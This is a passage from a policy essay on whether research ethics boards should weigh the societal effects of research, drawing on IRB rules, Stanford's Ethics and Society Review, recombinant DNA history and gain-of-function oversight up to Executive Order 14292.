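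These authors are advocates who draw on their own disputes with boards. Morris wanted to have his own brain scanned in front of his students, but the board approved the plan only after the semester had ended. It had asked, among other things, how he would obtain consent from himself. Mason hoped to study students who had been struck by lightning and never got approval. Neither dispute, as they describe it, involved the consequences of applying knowledge. Jussim's dispute comes closer to politics. After a participant complained about "biased" questions in a survey of academics' extreme views, he and Nathan Honeycutt went through three investigations in six months. The stories support the charge that boards can be slow and that people can use them to harass a colleague. They offer little evidence of how boards would handle societal effects if the rules allowed them to.

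Morris and colleagues think a science advocate would restore balance between investigators and people worried about participants. But the advocate could praise a study's likely uses, while the exclusion clause would keep everyone else from objecting to them. If a study's main danger lies in its later use, the board would hear arguments for that use but none against it.

In March 2026 the Academic Freedom Alliance, a group of university teachers, endorsed the Mudd Code. In *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026), the group complains that boards have drifted toward supervising the "political implications of research", which is close to what the exclusion clause was written to prevent. The endorsement adds little independent support, however, because Morris chaired the committee that drafted the statement and the code's other three authors sat on it.

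*How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, by Honeycutt and Weiss, praises the guidance. Honeycutt now works for FIRE, a free-speech organization. FIRE has suggested that the National Institutes of Health limit boards to the Belmont standards when they review research the agency funds, and set up a way to report boards that suppress or delay ethical research.

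Others would go further. The 2006 AAUP subcommittee wanted to exempt all surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior from review, as long as the subjects were adults able to decide for themselves. Carl Schneider, whose book is reviewed in The New Rambler's *Research Censorship on Campus*, wants to abolish review boards because he thinks they do much more harm than good. Someone can support the exclusion clause without agreeing with either proposal, and could even want stricter protection for participants while keeping boards out of public policy.

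### The same argument about AI

Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning group, made the argument from responsibility about AI in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047. This California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans before training. Ng objected that it regulated a technology when the law should regulate applications. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would go out of business or make motors too weak to be useful. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

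The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also treats research differently from use. It exempts models and systems developed and used only for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. But the Act only partly follows Ng, because it also places duties on companies that release general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. Lawmakers can therefore exempt research and still regulate the technology.

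General-purpose models strengthen the argument from competence in one respect. A reviewer who cannot guess what a mayor will do with a homicide study is even less able to list everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot. But these models also weaken Ng's comparison. A motor has to go into another machine before it can do much damage, and whoever builds one into a bomb makes a separate decision that the law can punish. A person can misuse a general-purpose model without building it into anything else. Its developer may also know more about its dangerous abilities than any customer or regulator, so regulating only applications may leave the decision to people who know less.

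### The later checkpoint

Leaving societal effects out of review means assuming that someone else will deal with them later. This assumption is obvious in the argument from responsibility, but the other arguments need it too. Poor forecasting is a good reason for a board to stay silent only if someone with better information can act before the damage is done. Leaving disputed questions to elected officials makes sense only if those questions reach them. Even the free-speech argument is easier to accept when courts can punish harmful conduct afterward.

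For much of the research that the National Commission had in mind, the assumption is reasonable. A study of housing payments changes nothing until officials act on it, usually in public, and a later government can reverse the cut. A new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before doctors can prescribe it widely. At each of these stages, someone has the authority to refuse and has evidence that the original review board lacked.

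Other harms have no such checkpoint. A study can lead the public to think less of an ethnic group without any legislature voting on it, and a later correction may not reach the people who read the first report. Courts can compensate a victim who can prove who caused the injury, but they cannot make a published method secret again. Laws on AI products and uses would have to take effect before the harm. If a company uses a new model inside its own laboratory before selling or releasing it, a law that applies at the point of sale would come too late.

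## The case for reviewing societal effects

Leaving harms to a later checkpoint works only if there is one, and many people who want review of societal effects doubt that there is. Robert Schwartz, the law professor who linked the exclusion clause to the dispute over race and IQ, also argued in 1983 that the clause distorts the judgments that boards already make, because they count the good uses of a study's findings and ignore the bad ones.

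### Counting only the good uses

The federal test weighs the risks to subjects (R) against the benefits to them (B) and the importance of the knowledge (K). Roughly speaking, a board can approve a study only if

R ≤ B + K

Boards don't put numbers on any of these, and "reasonable in relation to" is looser than "no greater than". But the inequality makes it easier to see what the clause removes.

Most of K lies in what people will eventually do with the findings. A trial of a cancer drug is important because doctors may later treat patients with the drug. Let G be the value of the good uses and H the harm from the bad ones. A full account of what the knowledge is worth would then be G − H. The clause takes out H and leaves G, so a board that follows it applies the test

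R ≤ B + G

when the complete test would be

R ≤ B + G − H

A board can approve research that its own members expect to do more harm than good. Suppose a study poses a small risk to its volunteers (R = 2) and offers them no benefit (B = 0). The board expects good uses of the findings to be worth 5 and bad uses to do 10 in harm to society. It can approve the study because 2 is less than 5. If it counted the harm, the net benefit would be 5 − 10 = −5, and the study would fail.

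Schwartz's example was research on fetal viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. In 1983 states could generally ban abortion only after that point, a rule the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. A hospital might want to test a treatment that could let infants survive when born two weeks earlier than before. If the treatment worked, states could ban abortion two weeks earlier as well. Two board members might agree on this forecast. The one who opposes abortion would see the earlier bans as a benefit and add them to the importance of the knowledge, while the one who supports abortion rights would see them as a harm and have to leave them out.

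A defender of the clause could reply that "importance" should mean scientific importance, or how much a study would settle, regardless of how the answer is later used. The board would then ignore both good and bad uses, and the asymmetry would disappear. That might work for a study of how children learn to count, but it fits medicine badly. Few people would give volunteers an untested drug just to learn an interesting fact. Researchers also justify their proposals by the uses they hope for, so a board that ignored those uses would have to ignore much of the application.

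Boards also couldn't simply stop counting knowledge as a benefit. Healthy volunteers who give blood for a study usually gain nothing from it. If the board gave the knowledge no value either, it would have no benefit to weigh against even the prick of a needle.

Boards may be able to count H under the present rule. The clause excludes long-range effects from the risks that boards should consider, but does not mention them in connection with the importance of the knowledge. An anonymous commenter on the second part of Hurley's PRIM&R post argues that this importance can be negative. Many board members would already hesitate to approve a study so weak that it would probably mislead people. By the same reasoning, they could count it against a study if people would foreseeably lose benefits or go to prison as a result. This fits the regulation's wording, but a board that treats the clause as a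 prohibition is unlikely to try it.

Another worry is that bringing society's interests into review could leave participants less protected. Megan Doerr and Sara Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, quote Albert Jonsen, a member of the National Commission, who saw a "slippery slope" if the justification for research "becomes a community good". They took the remark as a clue to why the clause exists, though Jonsen was talking about the principle of justice. His fear is about G in the inequality, because large enough promised cures can seem to justify almost any risk to a volunteer. Subtracting H can only make approval harder, so it would not expose participants to new risks.

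Schwartz did not accept that the danger of political or inconsistent decisions justified the clause. In the viability example, the member who counts earlier abortion bans as a benefit has already made the decision political, and the clause only stops a colleague from responding. Decisions will also be inconsistent under the clause, because a board whose members mostly oppose abortion will find the study more important than a board whose members mostly don't.

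This is a good argument that the clause fails to keep politics out, but a weaker one that removing it would do no damage. Members might argue more often, and more bitterly, once both sides could speak. A commenter on Hurley's post recalled a meeting where it became clear that some review board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. The commenter saw no clear basis for resolving such conflicts, but still thought that boards could not ignore the questions.

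### Whether anyone else will do it

Schwartz also claimed that if the board does not analyze these consequences, nobody will. Peer reviewers focus on a study's methods and promise, and the regulation does not give the job to university officials.

This claim is too strong in general, since new drugs and benefit cuts face later checkpoints. It is much closer to the truth for software that researchers can put online the day they finish it. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) point out in *Broadening the Ethical Scope* that computing lacks the widely used review processes of medicine and law. Some conferences have required authors to add ethics content to their papers, but by then the researchers have chosen their data and built the model, and they have little reason to start again.

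Hurley used the idea of a social contract to argue for earlier questions. Taxpayers fund much of scientific research and expect the results to serve the public. In return, scientists get considerable freedom, which Hurley considered compatible with asking them to think about how others will use their work. The argument applies most directly to publicly funded research. A company that trains a model with its investors' money has not made this bargain, though it may owe the public something on other grounds.

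Board members seem to think about societal effects whether or not the rules allow it, as Alan Fleischman and colleagues reported in *Dealing with the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (2011). They proposed that members be able to take such concerns to another venue, leaving the board to protect participants. They did not conclude that boards should have the power to act on these concerns. The National Commission's own reports proposed a similar division of labor.

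Doerr and Meeder found that people who work in research protection disagree about what the clause requires. Some consider it absolute. Others think "should not" differs from "cannot", so a board may sometimes consider long-range effects, and a few institutions have set up boards with the flexibility to do so. As a result, some advisers are unsure what to tell a board that foresees problems. Doerr and Meeder drew on their own experience, conversations with colleagues and "the occasional witnessed fracas" at conferences. Their evidence shows that the disagreement exists but not how common each view is, and they called for a survey of boards to find out.

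If members do weigh societal effects while officially ignoring them, researchers have no chance to answer their concerns. A member who dislikes a study's likely political use can object to the wording of the consent form instead. The researcher then rewrites the form and never learns the real objection.

### Harm to groups

The exclusion seems most out of date to people who study large collections of health data. Such research can cause group harm, which people suffer because they belong to a group or because someone has classified them as belonging to it, even if they never took part in any research. For example, a study of hospital records might lead an insurer to charge more to people with a certain pattern of illness, including people who have never visited those hospitals.

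Researchers usually strip names and addresses from such records before analyzing them. This gives individuals some protection, but as Doerr and Meeder point out, it leaves in the features that people share, which are the subject of the analysis. They cite the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' need for care. Removing every name from the records would not have helped these patients. The researchers who uncovered the program's fault calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

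Software can also sort people into groups they have never heard of. A model might identify people who walk less on Sundays and refill prescriptions late as more expensive to treat. Nobody thinks of themselves as a member of that group, so nobody is likely to organize on its behalf, and a review board could not invite a member to a meeting.

Informed consent, the usual protection for participants, does little to prevent group harm. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) explain that a person who refuses to join a study is still exposed to this harm if enough similar people agree. Information scientists call this the "tyranny of the minority". A fuller consent form would tell people about the danger, but they still could not escape it by refusing to sign.

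Doerr and Meeder do not want boards to reject every study that might harm a group. They expect the possible long-range effects to outweigh the benefits only rarely, once researchers have done what they can to reduce those effects. They also worry that boards could become paternalistic, deciding for a group what its members should fear, and they want people who have suffered group harm to take part in the debate over the rules. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024), a paper on portable brain scanners, goes further and recommends that boards expand their work to cover the societal impact of research with these machines.

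Waeiss and colleagues share the concern about group harm but reject Chapman and colleagues' proposal to address it through large changes to IRBs. In their view, the boards are already overburdened, members get too little training, and some don't know the regulations they apply. They also think ethics committees are poorly equipped to predict downstream consequences. They favor reviewing societal effects, but they too make the argument from competence. They add that when a board takes responsibility for the ethics of a project, the researchers may stop feeling responsible themselves.

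So people can agree that the clause leaves a gap and still want to keep the clause. If an IRB is the wrong body to fill the gap, deleting the clause would achieve little.

### The rules in Canada and Britain

The United States appears to be unusual in excluding societal effects from ethics review. Waeiss and colleagues state that it is the only country that prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. They make the claim in passing, without comparing countries' rules, but the main Canadian and British texts are consistent with it.

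In Canada, institutions that receive money from the three federal research agencies must follow the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*. Its principle of concern for welfare covers groups as well as individuals, and the policy lists stigma, discrimination and damage to reputation among the harms research may cause them. When a study is likely to affect the welfare of an Indigenous community, the researchers must seek to engage that community. A Canadian board that worried about findings embarrassing an ethnic group would therefore be applying national policy, though an American board that did the same might be violating US policy.

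Britain has separate ethics review systems for health research and other university research. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds much of the country's social science, expects researchers to aim for the greatest benefit to individuals and society while minimizing risk and harm. It also expects them to respect the rights and dignity of groups.

Neither the Canadian nor the British wording specifies how distant an effect committees may consider. A committee can see that a report on crime in one neighborhood may hurt the people who live there, but it still has to decide whether to consider a possible change in the law ten years later. Unlike in the United States, the committee makes this decision itself. Canada and Britain therefore show that a research system can do without a written exclusion, though committees that are allowed to consider societal effects may not regularly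 do so.

### How Stanford's review works

Stanford University took the other approach by building a separate process. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traced the idea to an email about a rejected grant, in which Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society.

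The founders used funding to reach researchers who would not volunteer for an ethics review. HAI agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

The process starts when applicants attach a statement, usually a page or a few pages long, to their grant proposal. In the first part, they describe the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their project's design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants had tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

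HAI next judges the applications on their merits in the usual way and forwards only those it would like to fund. At least two faculty members read each one. One works in the project's broad field and the other brings a different perspective, so a philosopher might be paired with an engineer. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments, but not the ratings or the reviewers' names.

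The full panel then meets to discuss the projects that caused the most concern. The panel tells some researchers that it is satisfied and they need do nothing more, while others have to reply. The panel's chairs handle these exchanges by email if the two sides are moving toward agreement, and in a meeting if they are not. The ESR then sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

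One of the larger grants in the first year was for AI tutors that the researchers would test in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors might replace teachers and whether the training data would include students from varied backgrounds. It was also concerned that software that learned to keep as many students as possible enrolled might concentrate on those who were easy to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel accepted the researchers' promises to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups, and work with experts on educational equity.

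The commitments were weaker in a project to develop a sensor that detects stress at work without touching the person. The applicants knew that oppressive employers might use it to watch their staff, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel pressed them, they explained how they would protect the data in their own study, but did not address what a company might do with the finished product. They finally agreed to describe the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Employers can ignore those papers, so the commitment may influence other researchers more than it protects workers.

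### The first year

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel sent all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29 percent) back for a reply. Three of these went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, though at least one member had wanted to veto several.

The ESR was therefore an advisory review in practice, since it required researchers to answer questions about consequences but seldom or never blocked their work. Under veto review, work cannot start or receive funding without the reviewers' approval. Applicants to HAI had to complete the process to receive funding, and the panel could recommend against them, but HAI did not have to follow that advice.

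Bernstein and colleagues coded the concerns in the 35 seed proposals. The most common ones are below, with the number of proposals that raised each.

| Concern | In researchers' statements | In the panel's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
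| Dual use, or misuse by someone else | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The 14 statements about consent and data security suggest that many researchers had trouble thinking beyond their participants. David Magnus, one of the founders, described a team developing wearable robots. The team had dealt thoroughly with the risks to participants but had not considered the privacy problems that could arise when customers wore the robots outside the laboratory.

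The panel raised at least one risk missing from the applicants' statement for 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that it approved without asking for a reply. This is some of the better evidence for the ESR because it comes from the documents rather than from anyone's opinion of the process. But the panel suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six projects, and one medical researcher complained that it had not helped with the hard part, deciding whether the good outweighed the bad.

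Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the seed-grant researchers, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Fifty-eight percent said the process had influenced the design of their research. Among those who had a further exchange with the panel, 67 percent said so. Everyone was willing to go through the ESR again, though 37 percent of those whom the panel had approved without further exchange would do so only if they had to.

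The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One team had planned a project mainly about well-being in buildings and reorganized it around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about. Survey respondents who said the review "influenced the design" may therefore have meant anything from a new research question to a vague intention.

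These results cannot show that the ESR caused the changes, because there was no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, and nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes or plans beforehand. Some teams might have made the same changes after talking to a colleague. A few participants said they had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, so the group probably included more enthusiasts than a random sample of computer scientists would. Researchers from a third of the projects did not answer the survey, and they may have liked the process less. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their analysis as exploratory.

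Even a perfect survey could not have shown whether the funded projects went on to do less harm, which is the outcome that matters most. Nearly three quarters of respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. That benefits the researchers, but a project can also escape criticism because nobody has noticed the harm it does. Measuring the harm avoided would require following the projects for years and estimating what would have happened without the review. It would be easier to run an experiment in which a funder randomly assigns half its applicants to the review, and independent readers compare the final research plans without knowing which ones were reviewed.

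The researchers were surprisingly willing to give the panel more power. No survey respondent moderately or strongly disagreed with letting it reject an especially problematic proposal. Of the 16 interviewees, 11 agreed to some degree, but five of those wanted the panel to reject a proposal only after a serious attempt to fix the problem. Engineers were more hesitant. One feared that funding would come to depend on a mixture of scientific merit and "societal good". A medical researcher noted that an IRB would be in real trouble if it approved too many experiments that turned out to be harmful, while the ESR would not, and so questioned how much authority the panel should have.

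Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for money elsewhere. This argument is fair while only one institute at one university uses the process, but they recognize that it would be weaker if every major funder adopted the ESR.

### Five years of reviews

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worked with over 250 researchers and covered more than $67 million in AI research funding. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures in response to a National Science Foundation request for advice on research ethics. Bias was the most common risk, arising in 80 percent of HAI projects. Deliberate misuse arose in 61 percent, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60 percent, loss of privacy in 45 percent, and harm from errors in the tool or model in 34 percent.

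Misuse was apparently a less frequent worry in the first year, when researchers raised it in 10 of the 35 seed proposals and the panel raised it in eight. AI became more capable after that, which may explain part of the rise. But from the second year the instructions to applicants also listed common issues, and people are more likely to mention a danger when they have just read about it. The percentages show how often applicants and reviewers thought of these harms, but not how often any of them occurred.

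The review of a project to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic found a serious risk before the work was funded, but nobody yet had a good way to deal with it. While writing their statement, the researchers realized from the examples in the instructions that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They offered to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought that a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger safeguards. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the ESR voluntarily for more help, which led it to start developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

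When no feasible safeguard can reduce the risk enough, the ESR tells the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the danger, and informs the funder. Stanford HAI did not report how often this had happened or whether any project had lost its funding as a result. It also gave no new figures on whether researchers had changed their plans, so most of the evidence about the review's effects still comes from the first year.

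The founders' main worry has been scale. Magnus observed early on that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. In 2025 Waeiss and colleagues still considered this the central difficulty, because the reviews take a lot of faculty time and can delay grants. They feared that a larger version would become a "perfunctory 'ethics checklist'". Bernstein and colleagues had suggested that staff, postdoctoral scholars or graduate students could read the proposals first and send only the difficult ones to faculty. They estimated that this would cut the faculty's workload by about half, since many of the projects posed no substantial risk to society.

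## The case for mandatory review of a few dangerous kinds of research

Stanford's reviewers spend much of their time on projects that pose no substantial risk to society. Supporters of mandatory review would instead require approval only for a short, published list of dangerous kinds of research, and let most research go ahead without anyone judging its consequences. Reviewers could refuse a project on the list, so this would be veto review.

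Supporters of mandatory review for a short list of dangerous research agree with defenders of the exclusion clause that a committee can't predict what a mayor will do with a study of homicides. But they think some dangers are visible in the research plan itself. If a team proposes to make a virus spread more easily, reviewers can see what could go wrong without predicting political decisions. Review before the work starts may also be the last chance to prevent harm, because nobody can recall a virus that has escaped. Most inquiry would stay free because few researchers would need permission, though those few would still have the complaint that Hamburger makes on behalf of everyone.

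All of this assumes that somebody can write a good list. Biologists and their funders have been trying for fifty years.

### The arithmetic of a short list

A hypothetical example illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of a short list. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which five are dangerous. Reviewers flag 80 percent of the dangerous projects they read and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

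If the reviewers read every proposal, they flag four dangerous projects and about 100 harmless ones, so about 25 of every 26 projects they hold up are harmless. Now suppose the funder writes a list that covers 50 of the proposals, including four of the five dangerous ones, and the reviewers read only those 50.

| Invented example (averages) | Review all 1,000 | Review a list of 50 |
|---|---|---|
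| Dangerous projects flagged | 4 | 3.2 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 99.5 | 4.6 |
| Share of flagged projects that are dangerous | about 4 in 104 | about 3 in 8 |
| Dangerous projects that go ahead | 1 | 1.8 |

The reviewers have not become any wiser. They do better because 8 percent of the projects on the list are dangerous, compared with half a percent of all the proposals. In general, if reviewers read D dangerous and H harmless projects, and flag a share s of the first and f of the second, the share of their flags that are right is

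sD / (sD + fH)

When nearly everything is harmless, fH swamps sD even if f is small.

With a short list, one dangerous project goes ahead without anyone examining it. Reviewing every project would catch 0.8 more dangerous ones on average and wrongly flag about 95 more harmless ones, or roughly 119 for each extra catch. That would be far too many if the dangerous project would merely waste a grant, but many people would accept it if the project could start a pandemic. Whether a short list is better therefore depends on how bad a miss would be and how long a wrongly flagged project has to wait.

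It also depends on the list. If the 50 projects reviewed included only one of the five dangerous ones, the other four would go ahead without review. The reviewers would see few problems and might conclude the system was working.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They acted before anyone had fallen ill, because they feared that work they and their colleagues were about to do might let bacteria carrying new genes escape from a laboratory and make people ill. They had no power to enforce the pause, but laboratories appear to have respected it.

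About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these conclusions into rules for its grantees in June 1976. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, or nearly two years for anyone who waited for the official rules.

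Some places waited longer. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments no longer needed its approval. Scientists had gained experience with the technique and tested one of the fears about it. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers working with mice in a maximum-containment laboratory found that bacteria carrying a tumor virus's DNA were far less dangerous than the virus itself. This is the only episode here in which anyone measured part of the feared harm while the rules were still under debate. No one has publicly traced an outbreak to the research of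 those years. The precautions may partly explain this, but the mouse results suggest that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

This is the best case for mandatory review of a short list of dangerous research. The pause was brief, experts wrote the rules, and officials loosened them as evidence came in. It is weaker evidence for reviewing societal effects, because the organizers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. The risk they addressed came from conducting the research, though it might have fallen on a whole city. An experiment can show whether a bacterium survives outside the laboratory, but it would be much harder to test whether a technique will widen inequality in thirty years.

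Parts of the early list survive. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) noted that NIH's grantees still need its director's approval before deliberately transferring drug resistance to bacteria. NIH now wants to replace the guidelines altogether. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The draft would cover naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and most genetically modified organisms, according to a comparison with the present rules (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to report any incident in the two highest-security kinds of laboratory. Public comment closed in October 2026. Even this much wider policy aims to keep dangerous material in the laboratory and does not address what people might do with the findings.

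### Dual-use rules and the bird flu papers

The US government became concerned about the misuse of research after 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. In the same year, scientists published an experiment on mousepox that made others worry that someone could apply a similar approach to smallpox. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council proposed closer review of seven kinds of experiment. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could give advice but could not forbid research.

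The board's first major test came too late for prior review, because the research was finished and the papers were written. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. That December the board asked the journals to leave out key details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

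Meanwhile, leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. The halt lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it ended in January 2013, the month before the US government issued two further policy documents. Again the scientists decided for themselves, and nobody measured the harm they feared. A year of discussion could not have measured it, because it depended on what an accident or a terrorist might do.

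The government's dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 came closer to a short list than any earlier policy. A project needed special review if it used one of fifteen listed agents or toxins and might also produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful. The researcher was supposed to notice the problem, the university to assess the risk and write a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency to approve the plan.

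A scientist can check a list like this in a minute, and two universities will usually reach the same answer. But a new pathogen won't be on it. When COVID-19 appeared, officials considered adding its virus to a related list of "select agents", which laboratories must register to possess. Health officials told GAO that this would burden the clinics trying to diagnose and treat patients, because the law let officials waive the requirements for at most 60 days in an emergency. In November 2021 they added only certain laboratory-made hybrids of the virus, so the virus itself stayed off the list for reasons unrelated to how dangerous research on it was.

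### The funding pause of 2014 and the four reviews that followed

In October 2014 the White House stopped paying for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. People call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. The bird flu papers were part of the reason, and two mistakes at government laboratories that summer were the rest. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax to a laboratory whose staff were not expecting it, and in July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room of the Food and Drug Administration. Neither mistake involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even very good laboratories have accidents, which changed how people thought about deliberately making a virus more dangerous.

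NIH identified 21 projects with experiments subject to the pause and let some resume early. The advisory board studied the question until May 2016 and concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review, namely work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. HHS adopted a review process along those lines in December 2017, and the pause ended after three years and two months.

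Under the new framework, staff at the funding agency looked for proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such an enhanced pathogen, and sent them to a group of experts from across the department. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the science was sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could handle an accident. It also had to weigh the risks against the "potential benefits to society" and decide whether the work was ethically justifiable. The department therefore required reviewers to consider society at large for a handful of projects with obvious stakes, even though it tells IRBs not to consider long-range effects.

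The group reviewed four projects, all listed on the *Research Reviews* page of ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the group. Two were studies of how bird flu spreads, which NIH had funded in 2013. The 2014 pause stopped the experiments in question, so the researchers used the money for other work. NIH referred both projects for review in 2018, the group found them acceptable with changes, and NIH released the funds in 2019. NIH referred the other two projects later, one in 2019 and one in 2024. According to ASPR, the group found their dangerous parts unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

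The published accounts disagree about the 2019 project. GAO reported that the group found it acceptable with additional precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. Either way, the risky experiments did not get federal money. The group's advice was not binding on NIH, but its objections seem to have worked much like a veto.

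The first two projects waited more than four years for permission to do the contested experiments. The review itself took less than two of those years, though its exact length is unknown because the record gives only years. For most of the wait, officials had stopped the research but had not yet decided who would review it or how. Because the wait was so long partly as a result of pausing research before designing the review, it is not a good estimate of how long consequence review normally takes.

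The small number of cases in more than six years does not show how many of the dangerous projects the framework caught. Nearly all of biology carried on undisturbed, which might please a supporter of short lists, but the number would also be low if agencies were failing to refer projects. GAO found that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", which left each agency's staff to interpret the phrase, and concluded that the department could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. The framework also left out surveillance of natural viruses, vaccine production, and research without federal money.

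No one knows how much harm the reviews prevented, either. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) examined studies and reports on gain-of-function research of concern and found none that definitively traced an illness or outbreak to it. Seven of the eight experts the auditors interviewed said the same. The eighth thought such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and a 2024 House subcommittee report raised the possibility. The harm from such research may therefore be anywhere from none to among the worst in modern history, and reviewers have had to work with that uncertainty.

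The benefits were almost as uncertain. Most of the experts agreed that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the skeptics pointed out that companies develop countermeasures against threats found in nature, and that a mutation discovered in a laboratory may never arise in nature. A committee in this field therefore has to weigh risks and benefits that experts disagree about. That is a reason to appoint people with deep expertise and plenty of time, and perhaps to be candid about how much of the result is judgment. The public has seen little of the reasoning, and in 2026 GAO was still urging HHS to share key information about how it reviews these risks.

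### Executive Order 14292

The government tried to fix some of these problems in May 2024 with a policy that merged the dual-use rules with the 2017 framework. The policy would have put more studies through special review, though *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024, reprinted from *Science*) described it as narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed at how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

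Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. COGR, an association of research institutions, was urging its members to hurry. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

The order's test had two parts. The research had to seek one of seven outcomes, much the same as those in the dual-use rules, and it had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), who had served on federal review boards, write in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* that the second part was new. University biosafety committees knew how to recognize the seven outcomes, but they had never had to judge societal consequences,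 and nobody had told them what counted as significant.

The order also dropped the list of pathogens, so that work with any agent or toxin could qualify. Delarosa and colleagues thought this sensible, because software can now help design organisms that no list covers. They also approved of the move away from earlier rules, which they said had relied on containment. The new test, they argued, assumes that containment will sometimes fail and depends on whether society could live with the result. But the order no longer limits review to a short list of research, because its test covers every pathogen and depends on an undefined phrase.

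NIH had to apply the order at once. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated two days after the order, announced the agency's first steps. In June, the agency began to end support for covered projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and to suspend the other covered projects. Researchers had until the end of that month to say whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

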